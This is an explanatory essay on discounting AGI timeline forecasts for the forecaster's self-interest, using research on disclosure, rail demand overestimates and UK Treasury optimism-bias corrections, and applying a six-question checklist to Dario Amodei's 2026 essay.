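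Later research supports the finding about advisers more than the finding about their audience. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful 2019 replication of a follow-up study by the same team, but the replication found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Most biased advisers believe what they say, so a warning about them is harder to act on.

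Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* suggests, based on an experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, that competition might make disclosure unnecessary. In the stock market, however, affiliated analysts exaggerated more when more analysts covered a share. AI companies also compete, but all of them gain if the public expects AGI soon, so a rival has little reason to correct a forecast that is too early.

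Even a clear warning may not help someone who has already seen the number. Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers to questions such as the size of the US population. Each suggestion was 50 percent too high or too low. The students' answers shifted towards the suggestions, and warning some students that the adviser was trying to make them guess too high or too low made no significant difference. A reader should therefore write down her own estimate *before* looking at a company's. Otherwise, the company's estimate of 3 years may already have influenced the 12 years in the formula.

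### Fixed corrections from railways and public buildings

Infrastructure planning has a much longer record of forecasts that somebody wanted to be true. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecast and actual traffic in the first year of 210 projects in 14 countries. More than nine in ten rail forecasts were too high, and the average overestimate for rail was 65 percent. Without two unusual German projects, the average was 106 percent, so about half the expected passengers turned up.

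Road forecasts were often wrong too, and half missed by more than 20 percent. But they were too low about as often as too high, as one would expect if the forecasters were simply uncertain. Uncertainty alone can't easily explain why nearly all rail forecasts missed in the same direction. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that rail promoters had learned that high forecasts help get projects approved. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports errors in all 14 countries, so one country's politics can't explain them.

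The forecasts could also be too high without anyone being dishonest. If governments build the lines with the highest forecasts, they will tend to pick the ones whose forecasters overestimated the most. But governments also use forecasts to choose roads, without the same result, so this is probably only part of the explanation. A similar selection must affect AI companies, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found one.

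The road data also suggest that disinterested forecasters can make large errors. The average error in Danish road forecasts rose from 3 percent to 55 percent in about a decade. The oil crises of the 1970s had briefly reduced traffic, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the fall were permanent, so they kept underestimating traffic after it recovered. Nobody seems to have gained from this mistake. Some AI forecasters made a similar one when they gave too much weight to the slower trend from before 2024.

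The UK government applies a standard correction for optimism to all planners' estimates. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives percentages to add to a project's estimated cost and duration, based on past overruns. For construction costs, they range from 24 percent for an ordinary building to 66 percent for unusual civil engineering. For equipment, software and "leading edge" projects, officials add 200 percent to the cost and 54 percent to the duration. The Treasury calls these figures upper bounds, but they are the average past overrun at an early stage of planning. Officials start with these figures and reduce them only when someone independent has verified that the planners have dealt with a cause of overruns.

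HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies the method to an unusual engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million. The 66 percent correction raises this to £166 million. If planners then spend £10 million on preventing a problem that would have cost £30 million, the correction falls to £36 million and the total, including the £10 million, falls to £146 million.

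A major advantage of a standard correction is that nobody has to accuse anyone of lying. The same 66 percent applies whether the planner is cynical or enthusiastic. Applied to AI, the figure for leading-edge projects would turn a promised 24 months into 37. That would be a reasonable first guess for a product a company already knows how to build. It would be much less informative for AGI, because the Treasury's percentages come from completed projects.

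### Who gains, and in which direction?

A reader needs to know which way a forecast is likely to be biased before deciding how much to discount it. The table gives a rough judgment of the direction for each kind of source, based on what that source stands to gain.

| Source | Likely bias | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Early dates and large benefits, which attract investors, customers and staff | Talk of danger can bring in careful recruits or rules that hurt rivals, but also bans and lawsuits |
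| Chip sellers | Early dates and low danger, since both help sales | A claim that AI will soon need fewer chips would hurt them, so they have reason to play it down |
| Investors | Whatever raises the price of what they own, usually early dates | Those who have sold, or who bet on a fall, gain from late dates |
| Safety charities | Early dates and high danger, which attract donations and support for regulation | A deadline that passes quietly costs them credibility |
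| Critics of the industry | Late dates and a low risk of extinction, which protect a reputation for doubt | They may exaggerate present harms, such as lost jobs |
| Governments | Early dates when they want funds or new powers | Low danger when they want to win a race or avoid regulating |
| Forecasting bodies | High importance for the questions they ask, which attracts grants | A public score rewards accuracy where questions resolve soon |

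Developers and safety charities disagree about much else, but both tend to gain from early dates, so their agreement on a date is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement between a developer and a long-standing critic is stronger evidence, because their biases probably point in opposite directions.

The table also shows why statements against interest are hard to identify. In September 2026, when Amodei called for slower progress, he noted that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Such criticism does real harm, but in the same essay he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, a forecast that would appeal to investors. His request for limits went against his company's interest more clearly than his view of how fast AI was improving did.

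### The danger of discounting too much

Finding a motive behind a forecast doesn't refute it, though readers may feel that it does. In the first example, the company's incentive made its announcement almost useless as evidence for early AGI. The announcement would count *against* early AGI only if the company were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true.

*Frontier Watch*, a 2026 forum proposal, argues that people with the largest financial stake are the worst placed to say when AGI will come, and suggests an index based on forecasters with no financial stake. This overlooks how much the interested people know. Company staff see models months before anyone else. Suppose an outsider has no bias, but so little information that her random error is 10 years. The variance of her forecast is 100, while that of the company's corrected forecast was 16 + 9 = 25, so the company's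 is four times as informative. The outsider becomes the better source only if the reader's uncertainty about the company's bias, τ, is above about 9 years. On the Millennium problems, anyone who discounted by motive alone would have wrongly trusted the Clay Mathematics Institute's president over Hassabis.

Readers can also often check the argument itself, regardless of who made it. The validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on who paid for it. If a company publishes a graph of its models' test scores, a sceptical reader should ask whether the company picked the tests and whether outsiders got the same results. Once outsiders have reproduced the scores, the company's motives matter little when judging them, but still matter when judging its claims about what the scores imply for 2030.

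### Six questions, applied to one forecast

A reader without time for formulas can get most of the benefit by asking a few questions in order:

1. Who paid for the forecast, and what do they want?
2. What exactly does it predict?
3. Who answered, and how did the organisers choose them?
4. What did they leave unpublished?
5. How accurate have the same people been on similar questions?
6. Would they have said it anyway?

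Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is a good test case. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he argued that world-transforming AI could be two years away and would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything".

Amodei runs a company that sells AI. His essay supports controls on chip exports to China, which Anthropic had already requested in 2025 and which would hold back its Chinese rivals. Quartz wrote that the essay read partly as "a positioning statement". The reader should therefore expect a bias towards early dates, though not every request in the essay is self-serving. For example, the transparency rules it supports would bind Anthropic too.

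The second question makes the biggest difference. "Could be two years away" isn't a median forecast. Suppose Amodei meant a 20 percent chance within two years. If the yearly chance stays constant, the median wait is about 6.2 years. A reader who expects 12 years and makes the same allowances as before would then move to 10.7 years. If she had misread the essay as a median forecast of two years, she would have moved to 7.7. The misreading would change her estimate by three years, nearly as much as the whole allowance for bias.

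Only one person answered, so there is no sample to examine, but he can see unreleased models and therefore knows more than most forecasters. A reader would most like to have his full probability distribution and the internal test results behind it. Without them, she can at least check his main argument, because Semafor reports that he was judging by current improvements, which outside groups such as METR measure.

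The record is short and slightly unfavourable. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, about two years away. Ten months later, the forecast was that it could be two years away. If the first forecast had stayed on schedule, the remaining time would have shrunk by ten months, but both statements are too vague to prove a delay.

He would almost certainly have said it anyway, since he had been making similar forecasts since 2024. An essay arguing that powerful AI was 15 years off would have been much more surprising. The announcement alone should therefore change a reader's estimate very little, and any larger change should come mostly from the evidence on recent progress.

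People disagree about whether Anthropic has since given up enough to make Amodei's warnings more credible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, responds to the company's 14-day waiting period for new frontier models by comparing Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90. He calculates that even if it took six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, which he calls an optimistic assumption, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Häggström wants a full stop rather than a slowdown, so he too has a reason to make the measure look small, but his arithmetic is easy to check.

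### What could forecasters do to deserve a smaller discount?

Companies and campaigners who want their forecasts believed could commission them jointly with their opponents. An AI company, a safety charity and a well-known sceptic might split the cost equally. Before anyone answered, they would agree on the wording, whom to ask and the resolution criterion, and promise to publish every result. None of them could then drop an unwelcome answer or choose the wording that suits them. Each could also write down in advance which result would change their mind.

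The sceptic's presence is essential because, if only a company and a charity paid for the study, a question that favours early dates could satisfy both. The three might also agree on something too vague to offend anyone. Requiring that a stranger be able to judge the outcome from public information would reduce that risk.

Organisations that forecast alone could make false statements more expensive for themselves. Suppose the company in the first example had to deposit a large sum with a third party and would lose it if AGI didn't arrive within five years. The company would be more careful about making its announcement. If the probability of announcing fell to 0.7 when the forecast was true and 0.2 when it was false, the reader's belief would rise from 30 to 60 percent, instead of to 33. The deposit would have to be large compared with the money the company gains from attention in the meantime,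 which is a lot for a company raising billions.

Some easier changes would also help. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend more transparency and accountability, and basing forecasts on the results of similar past projects. An AI company could publish a probability for each year instead of saying that something "could" happen, keep its old forecasts next to the new ones, and give the same figures to lawmakers, recruits and shareholders. A disclosure of interests should appear next to the forecast, with a figure for the forecaster's past accuracy. "Our last ten forecasts came true eight months late on average" is more useful to a reader than a note at the end saying that the author owns shares.
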